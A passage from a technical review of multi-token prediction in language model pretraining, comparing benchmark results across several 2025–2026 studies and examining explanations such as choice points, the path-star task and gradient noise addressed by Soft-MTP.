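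| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 22.7 | 22.3 | 27.2 | 28.5 |

On HumanEval, the small model solves about 10 more problems and the large one about 15 more. Most other scores change by no more than two or three points.

Other models in the same report give a rough idea of how much such scores vary. DeepSeek trained two more models of each size to compare methods of balancing work between experts. The small ones scored 27.1 and 29.6 on GSM8K and 22.0 and 22.6 on HumanEval, while the small model trained with the module scored higher on both tests, at 31.4 and 26.8. The large ones, which saw slightly more data, scored 70.7 and 74.5 on GSM8K and 40.2 and 46.3 on HumanEval. The large model trained with the module scored 74.0 on GSM8K, which is within their range, and 53.7 on HumanEval, which is well above it.

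DeepSeek's single module improved benchmark scores but hardly changed next-token loss on the Pile, a broad collection of text, at either scale. Training Teoh's 1.2-billion-parameter model on three additional targets, a stronger intervention, made perplexity clearly worse.

### Later comparisons

Three papers from 2026 propose other targets and also train models with ordinary token targets for comparison. These baselines may be somewhat weaker than they could be, since researchers presenting a new method have less reason to tune the old one, but the baselines are still useful as independent tests.

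In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) trained models with 340 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters on up to 104 billion tokens of educational web text. They used n = 4 and took three layers from the trunk, as Gloeckle and colleagues had done. They then continued training on either 20 billion tokens of Python or 4.2 billion tokens of mathematics.

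In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. They gave each model only one extra head (n = 2).

The following table shows how many points models with token targets gained or lost relative to next-token training. The first three columns are for parallel heads and the last is for DeepSeek's module:

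| Test | Gloeckle and colleagues, 7 billion, n = 4 | Zuhri and colleagues, 7 billion, n = 4 | Mahajan and colleagues, 8 billion, n = 2 | DeepSeek, 229 billion, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | +3.8 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| HumanEval | +1.2 | −1.0 | +6.3 | +9.2 |
| GSM8K | Worse | −2.7 | −3.8 | +1.7 |
| MATH | Not tested | −2.5 | −3.3 | +1.2 |
| Multiple choice | Slightly worse | −1.3 (MMLU) | +1.8 (ARC-Easy) | −0.9 (MMLU) |

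The sizes of these changes aren't comparable across columns because the tests differed. Zuhri and colleagues allowed 16 attempts at each programming problem. Mahajan and colleagues allowed 16 attempts at each programming and mathematics problem, and used a version of HumanEval with stricter checks. The direction of the changes is more informative than their size. MBPP scores improved in every study and HumanEval scores in three of four, while mathematics scores improved only in DeepSeek's.

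The chained design alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's gains in mathematics. When Mahajan and colleagues tried it with one module in an 8-billion-parameter model, the GSM8K score fell from 71.6 to 70.4 and the MATH score from 34.2 to 33.5. Programming scores improved, but the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 71.8 to 61.7.

Zuhri and colleagues had much worse results with chained modules. After the additional mathematics training, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for the next-token model. They suspect overfitting, although the training loss looked normal. Unlike DeepSeek's version, theirs used n = 4 and a shortened trunk. Neither difference obviously explains so large a drop, so the implementation may have had a fault.

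The third paper, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, covers a smaller scale, with 24-layer models of 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. Its main strength is that the researchers repeated the whole of pretraining, five times for the next-token model and three times for every other method. They set the amount of data according to each model's parameters, so models with token heads saw 12% to 21% more tokens than the next-token model. Even so, these models did worse on ordinary text:

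| Training target | Perplexity per byte | Average over 22 general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 1.683 | 40.4 |
| Parallel transformer heads | 1.712 | 39.3 |
| Parallel linear heads | 1.698 | 39.9 |
| Chained modules | 1.762 | 35.8 |

The differences look small in perplexity per byte but are larger per token. If a token averages 4.5 bytes, going from 1.683 to 1.712 per byte raises the perplexity per token by about 8%, and going to 1.762 raises it by about 23%. The parallel heads' drops in score on the general tests are about as large as the spread between repeated runs, so the perplexities are the stronger evidence.

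Chained modules did worse than next-token training on programming here too. In versions of the models trained on some Python, chained modules solved 0.2% of MBPP problems within five attempts, compared with 5.0% for next-token training. Fine-tuning on MBPP raised these figures to 2.5% and 11.4%. Parallel linear heads reached 16.4% after fine-tuning, 5 points above next-token training and well outside the spread between runs. Extra token targets can therefore help with programming even at a model size where they hurt general language modelling.

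### Changing the number of targets during training

If small models struggle with four targets at once, introducing the targets gradually might help. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025) tested this in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, using models of 1.3 and 3 billion parameters. Their forward curriculum starts with next-token prediction and adds one target at regular intervals, so with n = 4 the model trains on all four targets only in the last quarter of training. The reverse curriculum starts with all four and drops one at a time, so the last quarter is ordinary next-token training.

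They measured loss in bits per byte and tested grammar with BLiMP, where the model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair. The results for 3 billion parameters and n = 4 were:

| Training | Word pieces, bits per byte | Word pieces, BLiMP | Bytes, bits per byte | Bytes, BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.03 | 74.9 | 1.07 | 71.2 |
| Four targets throughout | 1.11 | 71.3 | 1.08 | 71.4 |
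| Forward curriculum | 1.09 | 71.9 | 1.11 | 70.4 |
| Reverse curriculum | 1.06 | 73.2 | 1.06 | 72.5 |

With word pieces, both curricula did better than four targets throughout but worse than next-token training. The reverse curriculum came closer to next-token training, as expected, since it ends on the task used in the test. With bytes, the reverse curriculum did slightly better than next-byte training, which fits the large gains that Gloeckle and colleagues found for byte-level models. The forward curriculum made byte-level models worse, but it keeps the extra heads nearly as good at drafting. The reverse curriculum leaves them almost useless for drafting with word pieces.

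Missing trunk layers are unlikely to be the main reason why small models do worse. The word-piece models in the table use transformer layers taken from the trunk as heads. Aynetdinov and Akbik also trained versions with linear heads, which leave the trunk intact. With four targets throughout training, these lost just as much quality, scoring 1.12 bits per byte at 3 billion parameters and 1.19 at 1.3 billion, compared with 1.11 and 1.18 for transformer heads.

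On BLiMP's tests of agreement between subject and verb, which are often close together, the 3-billion-parameter next-token model scored 83.6, while the one trained with four targets throughout scored 75.6. The forward curriculum recovered about a third of this drop.

All these models saw only 1.7 billion tokens, or 5.9 billion bytes, which is very little for their size. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity was 47 for next-token training, 50 for the reverse curriculum, and 57 for both the forward curriculum and training with four targets throughout, so the forward curriculum's small advantage in loss disappeared.

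The paper states in its results section that the reverse curriculum does not produce better text than next-token training, but states in its conclusion that it does. GPT-3.5 graded the word-piece models' output on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave the 3-billion-parameter versions 1.81 and 1.79, which supports neither statement.

### Predicting the order of tokens

Zuhri and colleagues think that the exact identity of a token several steps ahead is too hard a target. Their alternative, token order prediction, trains a second output head to rank the vocabulary by how soon each token will appear. If token v next occurs d_v positions ahead, its score is the window length minus d_v, and tokens that don't occur in the window get no weight. The head learns to match the softmax of these scores. The window length cancels out, which leaves

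$$q(v) = \frac{e^{-d_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{-d_u}}$$

where the sum covers the tokens in the window. After "So long and thanks for", with "all the fish" as the window, the target is 0.67 for "all", 0.24 for "the" and 0.09 for "fish". In a long window without repeated tokens, the next token gets 63% of the weight and the next four together get 98%. Zuhri and colleagues set the window to the full length of the training text, but by this formula the target barely depends on anything beyond the first few tokens. This fits their finding that windows of 4 to 4,096 tokens gave similar results at 340 million parameters.

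At 7 billion parameters, the new method averaged 51.4 over nine general tests, compared with 50.0 for next-token training and 49.2 for parallel heads. More than half of the gain over next-token training came from TriviaQA, which rose from 24.3 to 30.9. Results on specialized tasks were mixed: GSM8K rose from 53.5 to 55.6 and MBPP from 44.6 to 48.5, while MATH fell from 21.7 to 20.4 and HumanEval from 36.2 to 34.5. The comparison with parallel heads favours the new method, because it adds only one unembedding matrix in training and keeps all the trunk's layers.

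### Predicting a summary of the future

Mahajan and colleagues argue that the next few tokens may not contain the most useful information, so their extra head predicts a summary of a longer stretch of text. In the simpler version, the target is a list of V zeros and ones that marks which tokens occur in a window, regardless of their order.

The learned version first requires training a second language model that reads text from right to left. The extra head then learns to minimize the squared distance to this model's hidden vector for everything from x_{t+2} onwards. Because the second model has learned to predict x_{t+1} from that later text, the vector should contain what is relevant to x_{t+1} and leave out the rest.

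At 8 billion parameters the scores were:

| Test | Next token | One extra token | Token list, window 12 | Token list, window 100 | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 76.6 |
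| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 45.9 | 55.9 |

Learned summaries kept the programming gains from predicting an extra token and removed most of the losses in mathematics. They did not beat next-token training on GSM8K, and their lead of 0.9 points on MATH is smaller than its standard error. At 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's module did better than learned summaries on both programming tests. Every 3-billion-parameter model scored between 24% and 30% on the ARC tests, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so those scores are of little use for comparing the models.

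The standard errors come from three random seeds, but most of those for ARC round to zero. Separately trained models would almost certainly differ by more than that, so the seeds probably affected only how answers were sampled. If so, the uncertainty about the training method is larger than these errors suggest.

### Predicting the model's own vectors

LightMTP, the method that Czinczoll and colleagues propose, needs neither a second model nor additional logits. A small two-layer network g takes the trunk's final vector h_t and predicts the vector that the model itself will produce k positions later, at a layer two-thirds of the way up. The loss is

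$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(g(h_t),\, v_{t+k})\big)$$

where v_{t+k} is the later vector and cos is the cosine similarity. Training treats v_{t+k} as fixed, so this term changes only the weights that produce the prediction. One variant predicts a single vector and another predicts all k of them. Both add at most 1% to the number of parameters.

With k = 4, LightMTP almost exactly matched next-token training on ordinary text. Its two variants had perplexities per byte of 1.683 and 1.684 and averaged 40.3 and 40.1 on the general tests. In the programming experiment, the variant that predicts all four vectors solved 6.9% of MBPP problems within five attempts without fine-tuning, compared with 5.0% for next-token training. With fine-tuning, it solved 16.4%, the same as parallel linear heads, compared with 11.4% for next-token training. The single-vector variant gained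 much less.

The paper's claim that LightMTP is best on GSM8K is weakly supported. Models of this size solved about 5% of the problems in the required format. The best variant scored 5.7% and next-token training scored 4.9%, with standard deviations of more than 1 point. When a problem counted as solved if the right number appeared anywhere in the output, the scores were 43.8% and 42.0%, a difference also within the spread.

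The clearest gains were on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. A model trained on next-token prediction solved 46.4% of puzzles with unfamiliar targets. With k = 8, LightMTP solved up to 56.7% and parallel linear heads 58.9%. Token targets therefore gave the best result on this planning task, although they did worse on general text.

### Size, lookahead and compute

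The benefit of multi-token prediction doesn't grow with model size on every task, though Gloeckle and colleagues found that it did on programming problems. In Zuhri and colleagues' general tests, models trained with parallel heads scored an average of 0.3 points higher than next-token models at 1.8 billion parameters, but 0.8 points lower at 7 billion. In Mahajan and colleagues' tests, predicting one extra token improved HumanEval+ by 2.0 points at 3 billion parameters and 6.3 points at 8 billion, while GSM8K was unchanged at the smaller size and fell by 3.8 points at the larger. The 8-billion-parameter model was also trained on four times as much data, so training length could explain these differences.

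Longer lookahead is more likely to reduce model quality. In Gloeckle and colleagues' general language tests, a lookahead of four hurt performance, while a lookahead of two did not. Mahajan and colleagues trained a single extra head to predict a token drawn at random from a window of upcoming tokens. Widening that window from 4 to 32 tokens lowered all six scores, with ARC-Easy dropping from 72.2 to 56.4. On Countdown, however, most methods kept improving up to a horizon of eight, perhaps because every step of a short solution depends on the steps that follow.

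No two of these studies balance their comparisons in quite the same way:

| Study | What the comparison holds equal | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues | Data and total parameters | Models with extra word-piece heads have fewer layers in use at test time |
| DeepSeek | Data and the model used at test time | The module adds parameters and compute in training |
| Zuhri and colleagues | Data and, roughly, parameters | Token-target models have fewer layers in use at test time |
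| Mahajan and colleagues | Data | The right-to-left model roughly doubles training compute |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | The rule that sets data by parameter count | Token-target models see 12% to 21% more tokens |
| Aynetdinov and Akbik | Data | Linear heads add parameters, and transformer heads shorten the trunk |

A result is easiest to interpret when the model with more layers, data or compute does worse. Gloeckle and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model did better with fewer layers, and Czinczoll and colleagues' token-target models did worse on general text with more data. DeepSeek's gains came with additional compute, but one module adds little to a large model, so the extra compute seems unlikely to explain 15 more solved problems on HumanEval.

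Learned summaries are the hardest case to evaluate. Mahajan and colleagues don't count the compute used for the right-to-left model that produces the summaries, arguing that developers can reuse the model and that data is now scarcer than compute. Even if data is the limit, a developer could spend the same compute on a larger next-token model or a second pass over the text. Their experiments include neither alternative, so they can't show whether predicting summaries is the best use of that compute.

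## Why extra targets help or hurt next-token learning

Extra targets tend to improve programming scores and worsen perplexity, and researchers have proposed several explanations. All of them concern the trunk and unembedding matrix, which the heads share, because the extra losses can affect the model only through these weights once a user discards the extra heads. The extra losses can't change the ideal next-token prediction, because the first head's loss is lowest when it outputs the true probabilities, whatever the other heads do. They can only change which imperfect model a limited network reaches with limited data.

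### More weight on choice points

Gloeckle and colleagues argue that multi-token training gives extra weight to what they call choice points, tokens whose alternatives lead to different outcomes. For example, the answer to a question or a particular line of code can decide whether a text is useful, while a choice between two synonyms rarely affects the rest of the text.

Their example is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, A, B, C, D, in which only the step from 5 to A is hard to predict. With a lookahead of four, the hard predictions are:

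- At 5, the model predicts A, B, C and D. All four are hard, because B, C and D depend on A.
- At 4, it predicts 5, A, B and C, and three of them are hard.
- At 3, two predictions are hard, and at 2, only one.

That makes ten loss terms, or n(n + 1)/2 in general. A token that is hard to guess but doesn't affect later tokens, such as a synonym, makes only the n predictions of that token hard, or four in this case. The choice point therefore counts 2.5 times as much as the synonym, whereas in next-token training both count once.

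However, the number of loss terms doesn't depend on whether the text determines the choice. If A is the result of a calculation, ten loss terms train the trunk to do the calculation. If A is the name of a new character, no calculation can predict it, and the ten terms mostly add noise. Gloeckle and colleagues give variable names as an example of inconsequential choices, but a name that reappears within four tokens also gets extra weight.

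The argument also applies only to parallel heads. DeepSeek's chained modules receive A before they predict B, so only the n predictions of A are hard, the same number as for a synonym. Extra weight on choice points therefore can't explain DeepSeek's gains.

### The mutual-information argument

Gloeckle and colleagues make a related argument with entropies. Let X be the next token and Y the one after it, with everything conditioned on the text so far. Their mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The uncertainty about each token then splits into two parts:

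$$H(X) = H(X\mid Y) + I(X;Y), \qquad H(Y) = H(Y\mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

Next-token training deals with H(X), while two-token training deals with the sum:

$$H(X)+H(Y) = H(X\mid Y) + 2\,I(X;Y) + H(Y\mid X)$$

In the earlier example with "Los Angeles", "New York" and "New Orleans", the second word determines the first, so H(X|Y) is zero and the mutual information equals the first word's entropy, 0.97 bits. H(X) and H(Y) add up to 2.54 bits, which is twice the mutual information plus the 0.60 bits of H(Y|X).

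Gloeckle and colleagues then drop the last term, H(Y|X), because it appears again as the next-token uncertainty one position later. This leaves H(X|Y) + 2I(X;Y). The corresponding expression for next-token training is H(X|Y) + I(X;Y), so the weight on the mutual information doubles.

But the two-token loss does contain the dropped term. Averaged over a long text, H(Y|X) equals H(X), since both are next-token entropies. Substituting H(X|Y) + I(X;Y) for it gives

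$$2\,H(X\mid Y) + 3\,I(X;Y)$$

The weight on mutual information relative to the rest of the loss therefore rises by a factor of 1.5, not 2. Counting choice points gives the same factor, since (n + 1)/2 is 1.5 for n = 2.

Another difficulty is that these entropies describe the text, and training can't reduce them. For two tokens, the mutual information equals the total correlation, which is the loss that separate heads can never avoid. Gloeckle and colleagues try to connect the argument to training by replacing the mutual information with a relative version:

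$$I_{p\|q}(X;Y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_X q_Y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here p is the true joint distribution, q is the model's, and q_X and q_Y are the model's marginals. Parallel heads output only the marginals, and if q is the product of those marginals, the expression is always zero. One could instead build q by running the next-token head twice, but q's marginal for Y might then differ from the second head's prediction. The derivation makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the trunk learns more about consequential tokens.

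### The path-star task

Sometimes a writer has to choose a later word before an earlier one. Gloeckle and colleagues cite a line by Friedrich Hölderlin that ends "meiner durstenden Seele genügen" (roughly, "be enough for my thirsty soul"). The verb "genügen" requires the dative case and the noun "Seele" is feminine, which determines the endings of "meiner" and "durstenden".

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the star-graph task, which they call path-star, to isolate this kind of problem. Suppose the center is 1, the goal is 5, and the edge list is 9→3, 1→7, 2→5, 1→4, 7→2, 4→9. The correct answer is 1, 7, 2, 5.

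With teacher forcing, the model can predict 2 just by finding the edge that starts with 7, and it can predict 5 the same way, without looking at the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The shortcut fails for the first step, since edges lead from 1 to both 7 and 4. Working backwards from the goal would be easy, because only one edge leads to each of 5, 2 and 7. But once the model predicts the later nodes with the shortcut, they no longer provide any signal for learning the backward route. The model has to learn the whole chain of lookups from a single target, with no partial credit if one lookup is wrong. With ten candidate operations per step, a blind search would cover 1,000 combinations for three steps and 10 billion for ten. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge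 that this overstates the difficulty if a model can exploit the repetition of the same lookup at every step.

They trained models on 200,000 graphs of each shape, with randomly chosen node labels. The table shows the percentage of new graphs that the models solved. Arm lengths include the center:

| Graph | GPT-2 Large, ordinary training | GPT-2 Large, reversed answer | GPT-2 Large, no intermediate nodes | Small model from scratch, no intermediate nodes |
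|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the model picked an arm at random. When given a random first step, it followed that arm to the end almost every time on graphs with up to ten arms, as expected if it had learned the shortcut. Training on the first step alone didn't help, which suggests that this step is hard to learn without signals from the rest of the path. Writing the answer backwards made the task easy, so the network can do the necessary lookups.

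In the two columns without intermediate nodes, a meaningless placeholder replaces each answer node in the model's input while the targets stay the same, which removes the shortcut. The easiest target is now the node just before the goal, which the model can read off the edge list, and it can work backwards from there. During training, its accuracy did rise first for the later nodes. But the task is much harder without the shortcut, and the small model could not even fit its training data on most graphs.

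Unlike multi-token prediction, this method, called teacherless training, removes the ordinary next-token targets. Parallel heads keep these targets, so they keep the shortcut too, but they add predictions made without the intermediate nodes. Chained modules receive those nodes, so they can use the shortcut for every prediction. This may be why DeepSeek's design did worse than a narrow module in Ahn and colleagues' tests. The narrow module also beat next-token training when its lookahead was only two or three, too short to reach the goal from the center.

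### How a model learns to work backwards

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that even parallel heads with a lookahead of two can solve a small path-star graph. With 500,000 training examples, their model predicted every path correctly in graphs with two arms of five nodes, while next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data.

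One possible reason is that the extra head's targets range from easy to hard. At the third node of the path, the extra head must predict the goal, which it can copy from the prompt. At the second node, it must predict the node just before the goal, and at the center, the node two steps before the goal. Each of these targets requires one more backward lookup than the previous one, and the hard first step requires only one more than the last of them.

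The shortcut explains only part of the advantage of multi-token prediction. Huang and colleagues also tested models on binary trees, in which every node along the path branches, so the previous node never determines the next. Next-token models improved on this task with more data and parameters, but multi-token models still did better in most settings, especially when data or parameters were scarce.

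They then tested Countdown and 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions:

| Lookahead | Countdown, % solved | 3-SAT, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 6 | 63.2 | 82.0 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The gain on 3-SAT is enormous, but on Countdown it is less than 5 points even with seven targets.

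To explain the mechanism, Huang and colleagues analyzed a simplified transformer with two attention layers and a lookahead of two. The input is the edge list, followed by the goal and then the center. In one of their examples the input is 3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6, 0, 3, which means that the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the goal is 0 and the center is 3. The model has to output 6, and it can do so as follows:

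1. In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it. The last position copies the goal, 0. The position of the 0 in the edge 6→0 copies 6.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the place in the edge list where the goal appears, and reads the copied 6 there.

The extra head has to predict the goal, which always comes just before the last position. In the simplified model, this head reads the first layer's output directly, so its loss trains the first layer to look one position back. The second layer can then learn to match the goal with the edge list.

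In next-token training, the first layer gets its gradient only through the second. The second layer initially attends evenly to all positions, so the gradient it passes back mixes signals from all of them. The correct answer, 6, is somewhere in the edge list but never just before the last position. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient therefore pushes the first layer away from attending to the previous position.

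The proof relies on this separate path to the first layer, which the researchers built into the simplified model after seeing a similar pattern in trained ones. The proof also assumes the two layers are trained in separate stages, with the first frozen during the second. The researchers report similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes. Ahn and colleagues' parallel heads failed on graphs of that size, so success seems to depend on the model and the training set-up. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) is an earlier analysis of how extra targets help models combine known links into new paths, but according to Huang and colleagues, it offers no formal comparison with next-token training.

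### Tasks with many right answers

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu et al., 2025) extended the argument to tasks with many valid answers. In one task, the model sees triples of two siblings followed by their parent, and has to produce new ones. The natural approach is to choose a parent first and then two of its children, but the parent comes last in the text.

A next-token model can easily predict the parent from the two children, so training does little to make it plan the parent in advance. It then has to learn, pair by pair, which children share a parent. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are about 100,000 ordered pairs to learn instead of 1,000 parent-child links. By this argument, next-token training can still succeed but needs far more data.

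The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B with a mixture of next-token and teacherless targets, then generated text one token at a time. They measured the share of outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. On the sibling task and a similar one, which asks for three mutually connected nodes, this share was nearly five times as high as with next-token training alone, mostly because the model copied training examples less often. The connected-node task has no natural order, so writing the answer backwards would not have helped.

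Both versions of Gemma were given a random string before each example, and without it they produced almost no valid new output. Teacherless training helped a transformer with 86 million parameters much less or not at all. In news summarization, larger models trained with the method produced slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one dataset, but the results on the other were less consistent. There is little evidence so far that the large gains carry over to ordinary writing.

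### What next-token models already learn about the future

Next-token training still leads the trunk to encode some information about later tokens. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal vectors. According to Gloeckle and colleagues, these experiments show that ordinary models can predict some tokens beyond the next, though less well than models trained to do so.

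*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations for why a model computes features at one position that help predict later tokens. The first is pre-caching, in which the model learns to compute something now because it will be useful later. Training can produce this because later positions can attend to earlier ones, so the loss on a later token also sends a gradient back to the earlier vectors. The second is breadcrumbs, in which the features that help with the next token happen to help with later ones too.

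To separate the two, they blocked the gradients from later losses to earlier positions. They first built an artificial task in which the model occasionally had to output a sum of sines of the previous ten inputs. The model could manage this by computing each sine when its input arrived, although the value was useless at that point. Even when each value had a 90% chance of never being needed, the ordinary model computed it in advance. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the model with blocked gradients and 1.26 for always answering zero.

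On real text, blocking these gradients did little harm to small models such as GPT-2, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The harm grew with model size and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another way a model can come to represent features that don't help it predict the next token. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position also appears at others where it doesn't. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, gradients from later predictions and from these shared weights both helped the model learn to represent squares that had no effect on the legal next moves, while the immediate prediction had no clear effect. Probes also read these squares less accurately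 than the relevant ones.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that next-token and multi-token path-finding models both encoded a good deal of information about later tokens before generating the first token. On strings from a formal grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens.

These results are compatible with the failure on path-star, because gradients from later tokens encourage the model to prepare only if those tokens would otherwise be hard to predict when it reaches them. They would be hard to predict in the sine task, but in path-star the revealed nodes make them easy. Extra targets should therefore help most where the true text reveals the later steps, and least where next-token training already encourages the model to prepare for them.

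### Induction and polynomial arithmetic

Gloeckle and colleagues tested two abilities separately. One was induction, the ability to complete a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "AB" has appeared and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". They trained models with 1 million to 1 billion non-embedding parameters on children's stories, then replaced the characters' names in 100 test stories with random two-token names. They measured how accurately the models predicted the second token of each name after its first appearance.

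In models with 30 million parameters or fewer, training to predict two tokens produced much better induction than next-token training. The advantage was gone at 100 million parameters, and in larger models the extra target was slightly harmful. When the researchers trained on a mixture of nine parts books to one part stories, only the two smallest models showed the advantage. They conclude that the extra target helps a model learn to move information between positions, but is unnecessary once the model can do so.

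This is the reverse of the pattern on programming problems, where extra targets hurt small models and helped large ones. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that large models later gain more complex abilities of the same sort. The induction test can't confirm this, but it shows that a benefit can be temporary. The researchers give a similar explanation for the early gain on grade-school mathematics, which disappeared with more training.

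In the other test, models had to add, negate, multiply and compose polynomials, with coefficients modulo 7 and all powers from X⁵ upwards set to zero. Training problems had one to five operations. Multi-token training improved accuracy at every difficulty, even on problems longer than those in training, though accuracy on these remained low. It helped more than increasing the model's size from 30 to 100 million parameters.

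Experiments support this gain in arithmetic but do not support one explanation for it, that multi-token models learn to spread computation over several positions and so start computing hard tokens early. If they did, they should benefit more than next-token models from extra positions between question and answer. But when Gloeckle and colleagues inserted five or ten meaningless tokens there, the advantage over next-token training stayed about the same. Adding spaces and line breaks to programming prompts had only a marginal effect.

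### Noise in the extra gradient

Teoh makes the case for harm by splitting the gradient from an extra head into two parts. Let p be the extra head's probabilities for some future token, and let x be a list with 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. The gradient with respect to the logits is p − x, as in next-token training. Passing it back through the unembedding matrix W gives the gradient at the head's hidden vector:

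$$g = W^{\top}(p - x)$$

The next-token head predicts the same token later, when the text has reached the position just before it. Let q be that prediction. Adding and subtracting q gives

$$g = W^{\top}(p - q) + W^{\top}(q - x)$$

The first part is the gradient of D_KL(q ‖ p) with q held fixed, so it pulls the extra head towards the model's own next-token prediction. The second part is the residual.

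In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the next-token head gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "So long and thanks for all". If an extra head predicting the same token from one position earlier gave it 0.40, and "the" were the true token, the gradient for the extra head's "the" logit would be −0.60. The pull contributes −0.37 (0.40 − 0.77) and the residual contributes −0.23 (0.77 − 1).

If 0.77 is the true probability, the residual for this logit is −0.23 in 77% of cases and +0.77 in the other 23%. Its average is zero, so it only adds noise to each training step. A real next-token head makes errors, so its residual also contains a correction for them. As the model improves, this correction shrinks but the noise remains.

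Teoh measured both parts of the extra gradient in models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using chained modules and a lookahead of four. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared length of the average gradient over many batches by the gradient's variance between batches. This ratio was 4.1 times as high for the pull towards the next-token prediction as for the residual in the smallest model, rising to 4.6 times as high in the largest. Yet the residual made up about 80% of the extra gradient that reached the trunk.

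The residual also seems to point in an unhelpful direction. When Teoh moved the trunk's output vectors a step along each part, the step along the residual raised the next-token loss and the step along the other part lowered it. This is only indirect evidence about training, which changes the weights through an optimizer rather than changing the vectors directly.

### Soft-MTP

Teoh's remedy, Soft-MTP, removes the residual from the gradients that reach the heads and the trunk. If h_t^{(k)} is the vector from which an extra head predicts the token k places after the next one, the method changes the next-token head's input to

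$$\tilde h_{t+k} = h_{t+k} + \mathrm{sg}\big(h_t^{(k)}\big) - h_t^{(k)}$$

where sg marks a copy that passes no gradient back. The last two terms cancel, so the prediction stays the same. In the backward pass, however, only the term with the minus sign passes a gradient to the extra head. That gradient is exactly minus the residual, so it cancels the residual in the head's own loss. The full method scales this term to match the weight of the extra losses, and adds up the terms from all extra heads.

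Training with and without the residual gives a direct test of how much harm it does. These are the perplexities on held-out educational web text, the type of text used in training:

| Parameters | Next-token | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 | 4% |
| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 | 10% |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 | 28% |
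| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 | 47% |

Removing the residual helps more as models grow, as Teoh predicts. But it closes less than half of the gap even in the largest model and almost none of it in the smallest, so something else must cause most of the harm. Competition for limited capacity is a likely cause. Standard multi-token training raised perplexity by 4.9% in the smallest model and 3.0% in the largest, so the overall harm shrank with size even though the residual became noisier. This fits better with Gloeckle and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more.

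For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, Teoh also tested direct matching, which trains the extra heads on D_KL(q ‖ p) itself. The first three rows show perplexity. For the last four, Teoh discarded the extra heads and fine-tuned each model on mathematics or Python with the ordinary next-token loss:

| Test | Next-token | Standard multi-token | Direct matching | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 | 10.74 |
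| WikiText | 17.50 | 18.16 | 17.53 | 17.49 |
| LAMBADA | 14.16 | 15.00 | 14.30 | 14.07 |
| Average accuracy, eight tests | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.22 | 57.31 |
| GSM8K | 47.7 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| MATH-500 | 24.8 | 23.2 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| HumanEval, 64 attempts | 39.0 | 40.9 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| MBPP, 64 attempts | 58.8 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 61.0 |

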